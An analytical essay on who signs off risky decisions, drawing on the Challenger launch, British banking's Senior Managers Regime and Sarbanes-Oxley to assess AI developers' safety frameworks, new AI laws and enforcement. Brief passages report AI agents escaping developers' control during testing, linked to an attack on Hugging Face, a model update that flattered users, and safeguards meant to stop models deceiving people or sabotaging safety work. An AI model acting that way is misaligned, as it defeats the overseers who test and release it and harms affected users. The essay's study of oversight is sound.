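NASA followed every step of its approval process for Challenger. The process had four levels, with Level I the highest. Contractors at Level IV certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Project managers at NASA's centres (Level III) endorsed those certificates, and the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, reviewed them at Level II. Jesse Moore, the official in charge of space flight, chaired the final review at Level I.

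The sign-offs for Challenger's launch did not mention the problem with the O-ring seals in its boosters. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He waived it six times in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, certified Challenger's on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the problem and that the review records would show it, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of it in the records for this flight.

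Classification was partly to blame. NASA's projects had to log every "anomaly" and send it up to Level II, but the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as one, so Aldrich's office never received a report. Similarly, some AI models skip review because someone calls them minor updates. In both cases, someone decides what falls within the scope of review before anyone is asked to sign off.

### The recommendation and its reversal

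On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. The coldest seals on any previous shuttle flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past them. In a conference call with NASA that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm. Joe Kilminster, who signed the company's flight approvals, supported him.

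Mulloy argued that the data did not justify the limit. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Another Marshall manager had already said privately that if Thiokol persisted, NASA should not launch. Thiokol therefore had close to a veto, and NASA would probably have postponed the launch if the company had stood by its recommendation.

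Instead, Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about half an hour. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he and a colleague argued against launching, using a sketch and photographs of the damaged seals, until it was clear nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

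Lund later explained his change of mind by saying that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to prove that the boosters were ready. The evidence was too thin to prove either case, so whichever side had to prove its case was bound to lose the argument. Boisjoly had admitted on the call that he could not quantify his concern.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a new recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, was still arguing for a delay and told the NASA officials beside him that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

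| Official | Position | What he knew of Thiokol's objection before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager, Level III | Heard it in full |
| Stanley Reinartz | Mulloy's superior, Level III | Heard it in full and decided not to pass it on |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | Heard that some people at Thiokol had objected and that the matter was settled |
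| Arnold Aldrich | Programme manager, Level II | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight, Level I | Nothing |

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that the seals were a Level III issue, that Level III had resolved it, and that the launch broke no rule. Lucas said that Aldrich was not in his reporting channel and that Kilminster's signed page had reassured him. The page recorded the company's conclusion but not that its engineers still opposed that conclusion.

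The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. That is easy to say after a disaster, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have gone ahead.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to please a major customer. The men it criticised disagreed. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and said his notorious remark about having to wait until April was an objection to inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight. Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials also said the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

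A second contractor, Rockwell, was worried that ice on the launch pad might damage the shuttle. On the morning of the launch, its representative told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Rockwell's managers thought they had opposed the launch, but a NASA engineering director did not understand this as a refusal. The commission found the advice ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the explosion. One of its members, General Donald Kutyna, said that a contractor at a launch conference must say go or no-go, and that "maybe" isn't an answer. Similarly, if a safety reviewer writes that there are "remaining concerns" about an AI model, a chief executive can read that as approval.

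### Override or habit

The simplest explanation is that managers under pressure overruled engineers who knew better. Boisjoly took roughly this view, and in *Ethical Decisions* he called the private discussion an unethical forum for making the decision. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the commission's similar interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

After years studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that the launch was a terrible mistake but not misconduct. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* calls the alternative she rejects the "amoral calculator", meaning someone who weighs costs and benefits and knowingly does wrong.

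Vaughan's own explanation is the "normalization of deviance". Shuttles kept coming back with damaged seals. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers studied the damage and made a repair each time, and the next shuttle also returned, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which the layers of an organisation keep information from reaching people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

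Vaughan's account is the better explanation of the months before the launch. Mulloy waived the constraint openly enough to leave a record, and even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in warmer weather. Vaughan's account is less convincing about the half-hour break, when four managers reversed a safety recommendation soon after an important customer had attacked it. Mason said that the discussion had brought out tests in which damaged seals still held, so the managers had a technical argument, but they found it only after the customer had objected.

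The two explanations require different remedies. The threat of punishment may restrain a manager who knows a launch is dangerous, but it won't do much to restrain one who has come to think the danger is normal. That manager needs to hear from someone who hasn't grown used to it.

### What changed after each accident

After the Challenger accident, NASA appointed new directors at three of its centres, moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters, and set up a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. These changes addressed the failure to pass information upwards.

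On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart on its way back to Earth, again killing seven people. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch, as foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* concludes that NASA's culture had survived the earlier reforms intact, along with many of its old practices. Warwick reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances".

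In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. A manager responsible for a launch could then no longer impose a constraint and lift it himself. The Board had "no confidence" that other fixes would make the shuttle safer without changes to the organisation, and it predicted that people inside NASA would resist those changes.

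A dispute in June 2006 tested the new arrangements. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" for a launch of the shuttle Discovery, because the tank could still shed dangerous foam. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and ordered the launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery came back safely, though that doesn't prove he was right. Griffin was free to overrule the two officials, but he had to do so under his own name.

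### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Banks rarely have a single event like a rocket launch, but their executives have often escaped blame for disasters. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission remarked that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", having found that senior bankers pleaded ignorance or hid behind collective decisions after the financial crisis.

Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later came to cover insurers and most other financial firms. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how it works. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, and it runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA.)

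A firm must normally get a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management role. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities listing what that person answers for, and the firm draws up a Responsibilities Map of how all the roles fit together. The firm must assign some duties, such as overseeing the treatment of whistleblowers, to a named person. These documents serve much the same purpose as a RACI chart, but the regulators receive them, so a chief executive who takes back a colleague's responsibility has to leave a record outside the company.

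Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control the business they are responsible for, and must still supervise any work they delegate. A manager who did not know about a serious problem may therefore be at fault for failing to look. Sensible precautions are a defence, even if something went badly wrong. The regulators can fine managers who fall short or ban them from the industry, and separate pay rules let banks cancel or recover bonuses.

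### Better behaviour, by the firms' own account

The PRA surveyed 140 firms for its evaluation and received 120 replies. Among those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulates.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its own rules worked, a problem it acknowledged in urging caution. The sample size matters less, since a random sample of 120 would put a figure like 95% within about four percentage points of the truth. The PRA also cited a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an independent body, in which the share of employees who believed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019.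 That is more persuasive because employees were judging their leaders, though changes in the mix of employees surveyed and other events in banking over those years may explain some of the rise.

The evaluation measured few outcomes, and these were less favorable to the regime. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, or roughly one for every 490 senior management functions. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. It did not compare the number of bank failures or scandals with the number expected without the regime, which would be extremely hard to estimate.

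Half of the firms also said that the industry had become more averse to risk. Some attributed this partly to uncertainty about how much paperwork the regulators expected. Parliament presumably wanted managers to be cautious about dangerous loans, but managers can also show caution by collecting memos that spread the blame.

### Two senior managers in 80,000

The regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reports 68 FCA investigations into senior managers since 2017, based on a freedom of information request. The FCA had closed 35 of them, and only two managers had received a final notice, the document that imposes a penalty.

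The best-known case is that of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA together fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. The FCA later banned him from senior roles and fined him £1.8 million over a letter it considered misleading about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley contested the decision, and a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine.

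The FCA also began to open fewer cases. HSF Kramer, a law firm, obtained figures showing 12 new investigations of senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024. The FCA was trying to concentrate on fewer cases and finish them faster.

Britain has roughly 80,000 senior managers, according to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*, so two final notices amount to one for every 40,000. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that the regime had raised standards without needing "a huge amount of very aggressive enforcement". He may be right, because there would be few people to punish if the regime deterred misconduct, but the figures would look the same if the regulator failed to catch offenders. We can't tell which explanation is correct without knowing how many serious failures there were, which nobody publishes.

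The threat of punishment may deter managers more because they fear it than because it is likely. A ban ends a career, and an investigation can last years even if it leads to no penalty. Managers who have signed a statement of their responsibilities can also picture themselves in front of an investigator, as McDonald did the night before the Challenger launch.

### Lighter rules

The British government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, proposes letting firms fill some senior roles by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. It would also remove the detailed rules on Statements of Responsibilities from the statute and let the regulators decide what to require. Most firms that responded had complained about having to update the statements for small or temporary changes.

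The regulators made a first set of smaller changes themselves, and most took effect on 24 April, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). The remaining changes need a new law. In July the bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

The duty to take reasonable steps and the penalties would remain. The government is cutting the parts that produce paperwork, which always had the weakest evidence of benefit. But a written statement also stops an executive from claiming afterwards that someone else was responsible, so accountability will depend heavily on what the regulators replace it with.

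### Signing the accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to sign a certification for each quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers.

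An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million. If the act was wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

Studies of the results are mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the law passed, companies relied less on accounting estimates to flatter their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions can harm a company more than a generous estimate does, and an executive can truthfully certify the resulting accounts. The law also tightened the supervision of auditors, so it is hard to say how much of either change came from the signatures.

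In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices reacted no differently for companies that certified on time than for those that did not. Investors may have already known which accounts to trust, or they may have thought certification added nothing.

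Criminal convictions for false certification have been rare. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial on the charge. Five of the company's former finance chiefs, who had admitted to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, testified against him. Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. One of the five, Weston Smith, had pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification.

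The words "to their knowledge" make such cases hard to prove and give a cautious executive a reason to avoid learning too much. Britain's duty of reasonable steps is tougher in this respect because it covers what the manager did to find out. But a certificate is tied to one document on one date, so it is easier to establish what the signer said.

### When a signature restrains anyone

Greater independence improved sign-off at NASA more than any other change. In 1986 the engineers could get their objection to Aldrich only through Kilminster, whose company depended on NASA's business, or through Mulloy and Reinartz, who had wanted to launch. By 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety could speak to Griffin directly.

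AI developers are in a weaker position than NASA was because their reviewers are less independent. Thiokol was a separate company with a near-veto, and it still gave in to NASA within half an hour. The reviewers of AI models are mostly employees of the company that wants the release, and outside assessors depend on that company for access. A reviewer therefore needs to be able to take concerns to someone who gains nothing from the release, as well as not having to take orders from the chief executive.

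A written record helps if it captures the disagreement before the decision is made. Kilminster's fax met the deadline but left out the disagreement, so it did more harm than sending no fax would have. A useful record would have included Lund's original recommendation, the names of the engineers who still supported it, and the reasons for overruling them. For AI, the record should also specify in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, because it usually will be. Thiokol's engineers could cite a temperature, but an AI tester may only have a feeling that a model is slightly off, as OpenAI's testers did before the release of the update that flattered users.

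Consequences for the signer are the hardest condition to assess, because the evidence from banking is largely what bankers say about themselves. The timing of the consequences probably matters as much as their size. Thiokol's managers would have displeased an important customer that same night by refusing, while the consequences of a wrong approval were uncertain and might never have reached them. An AI executive deciding on a release in a close race faces a similar choice, except that much of the harm from a mistake could fall on people with no connection to the company.

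Someone outside the company must also be able to impose penalties. Bank regulators can refuse to approve a senior manager and can ban one later, whereas AI developers choose their own safety officers. The chief executive of an AI developer publicly traded in the United States must certify its accounts under threat of prison. Amodei faces no such threat under Anthropic's own policy when he approves a report on whether its models are safe.

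## What published safety frameworks and laws require

British bank regulators receive a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. The nearest public equivalent for an AI developer is its safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

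They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. A company could score from 0% on a criterion, if its framework did not mention it, to 100%, if the coverage was exemplary. A score of 50% meant decent information with important gaps. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked all 780 results.

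Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On governance, which covers who decides and who checks, scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. OpenAI scored 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

| What the framework should contain | Result for the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A protocol for go/no-go decisions | Ten score at least 50% |
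| Owners for each risk | Seven score 10% or less |
| People whose job is to challenge management | Seven score 10% or less |
| Oversight by a board risk committee | Nine score 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Seven score 0% |
| An executive risk officer | The median is 0% |

Most companies have written down how they decide whether a model may go ahead, but few have assigned anyone independent to check that decision. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but only 50% for challenge, because its leaders can decide without the group. It scored 0% for internal audit. Anthropic was the only company to score above 25% for a risk officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

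These gaps seem to result more from choice than from technical difficulty. A company that copied the best governance practice from each of the others would score 75%, nearly four times the median, and the difference between those two scores was larger for governance than for any other area. Banks have had risk officers and auditors for decades, whereas measuring the danger of a new model may require methods that nobody has invented yet. But some of the best scores came from companies that are not leading developers, which may find strong promises easier to make because their models seldom test them. The United Arab Emirates company G42, for example, scored 90% for its risk committee. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

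### Good documents and good conduct

The study's main limitation is that it scores documents rather than conduct. A company can score well while ignoring its own framework, or badly because its framework is short, even if its practice is careful. xAI scored 75% for its written whistleblower protections, but Devin Kim alleges that the company fired him for complaining about Grok's safety, and that claim is before the court. Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta, though AI Lab Watch, which rates safety practice more broadly, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

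Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have also revised their frameworks since the study, and OpenAI added a second one in May 2026, so the scores are best read as describing the industry in late 2025.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*.

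The one-page section on responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European rules. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for European purposes. The section doesn't specify, by name or job title, who owns a risk, approves a release or can override a reviewer. For "additional detail" it refers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive or a delegate decides and the board can reverse the decision. Neither document gives each risk an owner.

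OpenAI is more specific about who may propose changes to its framework. It lists seven people or groups, including the general counsel, the chief information security officer and the SAG. The legal department runs the process and presents material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and to the Irish directors "for oversight". That wording doesn't make clear whether either body could refuse a change.

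European regulators may know more, because OpenAI publishes only a summary of what it prepares for them. But readers in California have no fuller version to consult.

OpenAI designates the new framework as its official one under Californian law, and uses the *Preparedness Framework* to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic has also had a separate compliance framework since December 2025, which SaferAI set aside because the Responsible Scaling Policy was more comprehensive. The promises that outsiders have studied most closely may therefore not be the ones a state can enforce. A regulator could argue that OpenAI made the appendix part of its official framework by referring to it, but no court has settled the point.

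### Three laws and the people they reach

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first American law to regulate frontier developers. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether it is doing so. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The company chooses these practices and isn't required to name anyone.

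A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's amendment eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 would probably have been lawful under this rule.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. A large developer must give them an anonymous channel and share what they report with its officers and directors every quarter. It must exclude any officer or director whom a report accuses, which is the law's only provision for cases where an executive may be the problem.

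The protection doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may tell. This gap matters at OpenAI, where Tomek Korbak shared a worry with an invited investigator in the course of his job. Someone who did the same would have to look for protection elsewhere.

The European Union goes furthest in allocating responsibility. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Under the Code, signatories divide responsibility four ways. In the arrangement it treats as sufficient:

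- A board committee, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run the activities that create the risk.
- An internal or external auditor gives the board assurance that the system works.

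Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers were also its chief technology officer and its chief science officer, so neither would have fitted easily into the monitoring role in the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic may have given that role to somebody else. The public often can't check, because companies send the full framework to the EU's AI Office and only have to publish a summary. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta refused to sign.

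New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that replaced much of the text with language close to California's and cut the highest fine from $30 million to $3 million. Developers must still report safety incidents sooner in New York, within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

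| Law | What it asks about responsibility | Maximum penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A description of internal governance | $1 million per violation | The company |
| EU AI Act and Code | Oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, each allocated to someone | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The company |

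None of the three penalises an executive for approving a release against the company's own rules. The Code comes closest, because it lets a regulator find out which executive held which job. In British banking, a regulator with that information could also ban the executive from the industry.

The American fines are also small. At its 2025 rate of profit, Meta would earn back a $1 million fine in about nine minutes. The number of violations could matter more than the size of each fine, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

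### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about that question came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "High" for cyberattack capability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore the law.

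The dispute was over a clause in OpenAI's framework that required special safeguards for models with high cyber capability, to stop them deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the group had misread the clause. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. According to its tests and internal experts, including the SAG, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

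OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the clause didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI may well have read its own clause as its drafters intended. Its position is weaker on timing, because it published the clarification in the safety report released with the model. The company was settling what a rule meant while deciding whether the rule applied to a product it wanted to sell. Everyone known to have taken part in that scope decision worked for OpenAI. Nothing suggests that an executive bypassed the process, since the company says the model completed it.

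The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed.

The dispute also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking a firm promise, but a statement that it "may consider" a safeguard is very hard to break. SaferAI marks companies down for such language, but a cautious company lawyer would probably recommend it. A law that enforces companies' own promises needs to set minimum requirements for what they promise, or it will favor the companies that promise least.

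### Executives under older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed 27. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies.

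OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later, but the state has not yet named an executive. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each company, the total would be $400,000. The state is also seeking a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter far more than the penalties.

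Fifteen other attorneys general had written to Altman by name in August. But the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its partners addressed all their demands to the company, including a demand that no employee suffer consequences for lawful whistleblowing.

Florida sued Altman himself along with OpenAI. In a statement from his office, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accused both of ignoring safety warnings and endangering children. These are allegations, and they concern harm to ChatGPT's users, not the approval of a frontier model. New Mexico's suit against Musk is similar in that respect. Both states sued a company's leader without waiting for an AI law that allowed it.

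The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has begun seeking testimony from AI company executives. Its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI became public in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each 50-page subpoena requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, without naming them.

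The FTC can demand testimony without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and it had warned investors that it was likely to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive conduct, so it has no general power to decide whether a release was safe enough. However, courts have long allowed the agency to pursue executives who took part in a company's deception or had the authority to control it. An executive who told the public that a model had passed a review, knowing that it hadn't, could face FTC action even if SB 53 did not exist.

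Testimony could also reveal what the frameworks leave out, because an investigator can ask who approved a particular release, what that person had read and who objected. Most of what is known about Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board came out when lawyers questioned people under oath for a different purpose.

### Three lines of defence

In *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposes that AI developers adopt a model that banks use widely. It divides everyone who deals with risk into three groups. The first line is the researchers and product managers who create the risk and must manage it. The second line, such as a risk or compliance team, advises and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and reports to the board without going through management. The EU's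 Code follows much the same pattern.

Internal audit is the part of risk governance that AI developers most clearly lack. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors could identify risk practices that don't work, give the board more accurate information about risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

An auditor could have helped in several of the known cases. At Google, an auditor could have compared the reviewers' draft on Bard with the version that reached senior leaders. At OpenAI, a routine check of who could stop a hacking test might have exposed the confusion before the agents did. An auditor would also have spared directors such as Helen Toner from having to discover missing approvals themselves.

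Internal auditors usually check a process after it has run, so they would rarely stop a launch. They also need the board's protection, because they will soon soften their criticism if the chief executive can cut their budget or dismiss the head of their team.

The three lines of defence model also has a discouraging record in banking. The parliamentary commission that led to Britain's Senior Managers Regime found in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had charts and committees, but responsibilities had blurred, and people in the second and third lines lacked the status to challenge those who earned the money. Schuett acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well the model works. Its most valuable part for an AI developer is probably the auditor's direct access to the board, which a company could set up without adopting the rest.

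### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, starts with the person who makes the decision. It calls for a name, a date, a number and a stop that has been tested, but a company that has never stopped anything can still pass by saying so.

Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to judge companies by how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, rather than by how often the companies stop, because many stops could mean either vigilant reviewers or careless work earlier on. Their measure would help outsiders understand OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1, where they know the result but not whether anyone had to be persuaded.

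They propose three measures:

- Before acting, the company records who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether it can undo the decision. If someone overrides a warning, the public summary gives that person's name. The names of those who objected stay confidential.
- An outside supervisor works inside the company, with money from a common fund and the power to halt a short list of actions, such as a large training run. The evaluators now joining the laboratories have the access but not the power.
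- The company publishes how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it, along with a rule on what they must finish before the next step.

The first and third measures could begin with publication alone. The second needs a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that only a law would bind a company that wanted to get out of it. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

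A common objection is that naming individuals as responsible makes them avoid blame instead of danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise it themselves, with the example of a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. About half the firms in the British banking survey said personal accountability had made their industry more risk-averse.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. If a bad launch harms society nine times as much as a good one benefits it, a launch is worthwhile when the chance of a bad outcome is below 10%. An executive who personally stands to lose 99 times as much from a bad launch as they would gain from a good one will refuse whenever that chance is above 1%. Society then loses the worthwhile launches whose risk falls between 1% and 10%.

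For the severe harms that safety frameworks cover, though, this distortion may be tolerable or even useful. Even a frightened executive may be less cautious than the public would want, because the executive can lose a career and a fortune while the public could lose thousands of lives. A company can also release a delayed model a month later, whereas a patient who is refused treatment may die.

Defensive paperwork is the more serious risk. A worried executive can commission reassuring reports and launch anyway, which protects only the executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by whether the executive disclosed the evidence and answered each warning in writing, rather than by the outcome. They admit that this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. It should at least make a reassuring report less useful to an executive who left a warning unanswered.

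Companies might also put the wrong name on the record. Joe Kilminster signed the fax that cleared Challenger for launch, although Jerald Mason was the most senior manager in the room. An AI developer could name its safety lead as the owner of every release while the chief executive kept making the decisions, and the safety lead would then take the blame for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a person senior enough for naming them to be meaningful. For a flagship model, that is nearly always the chief executive. The record should also name the person who could have refused.
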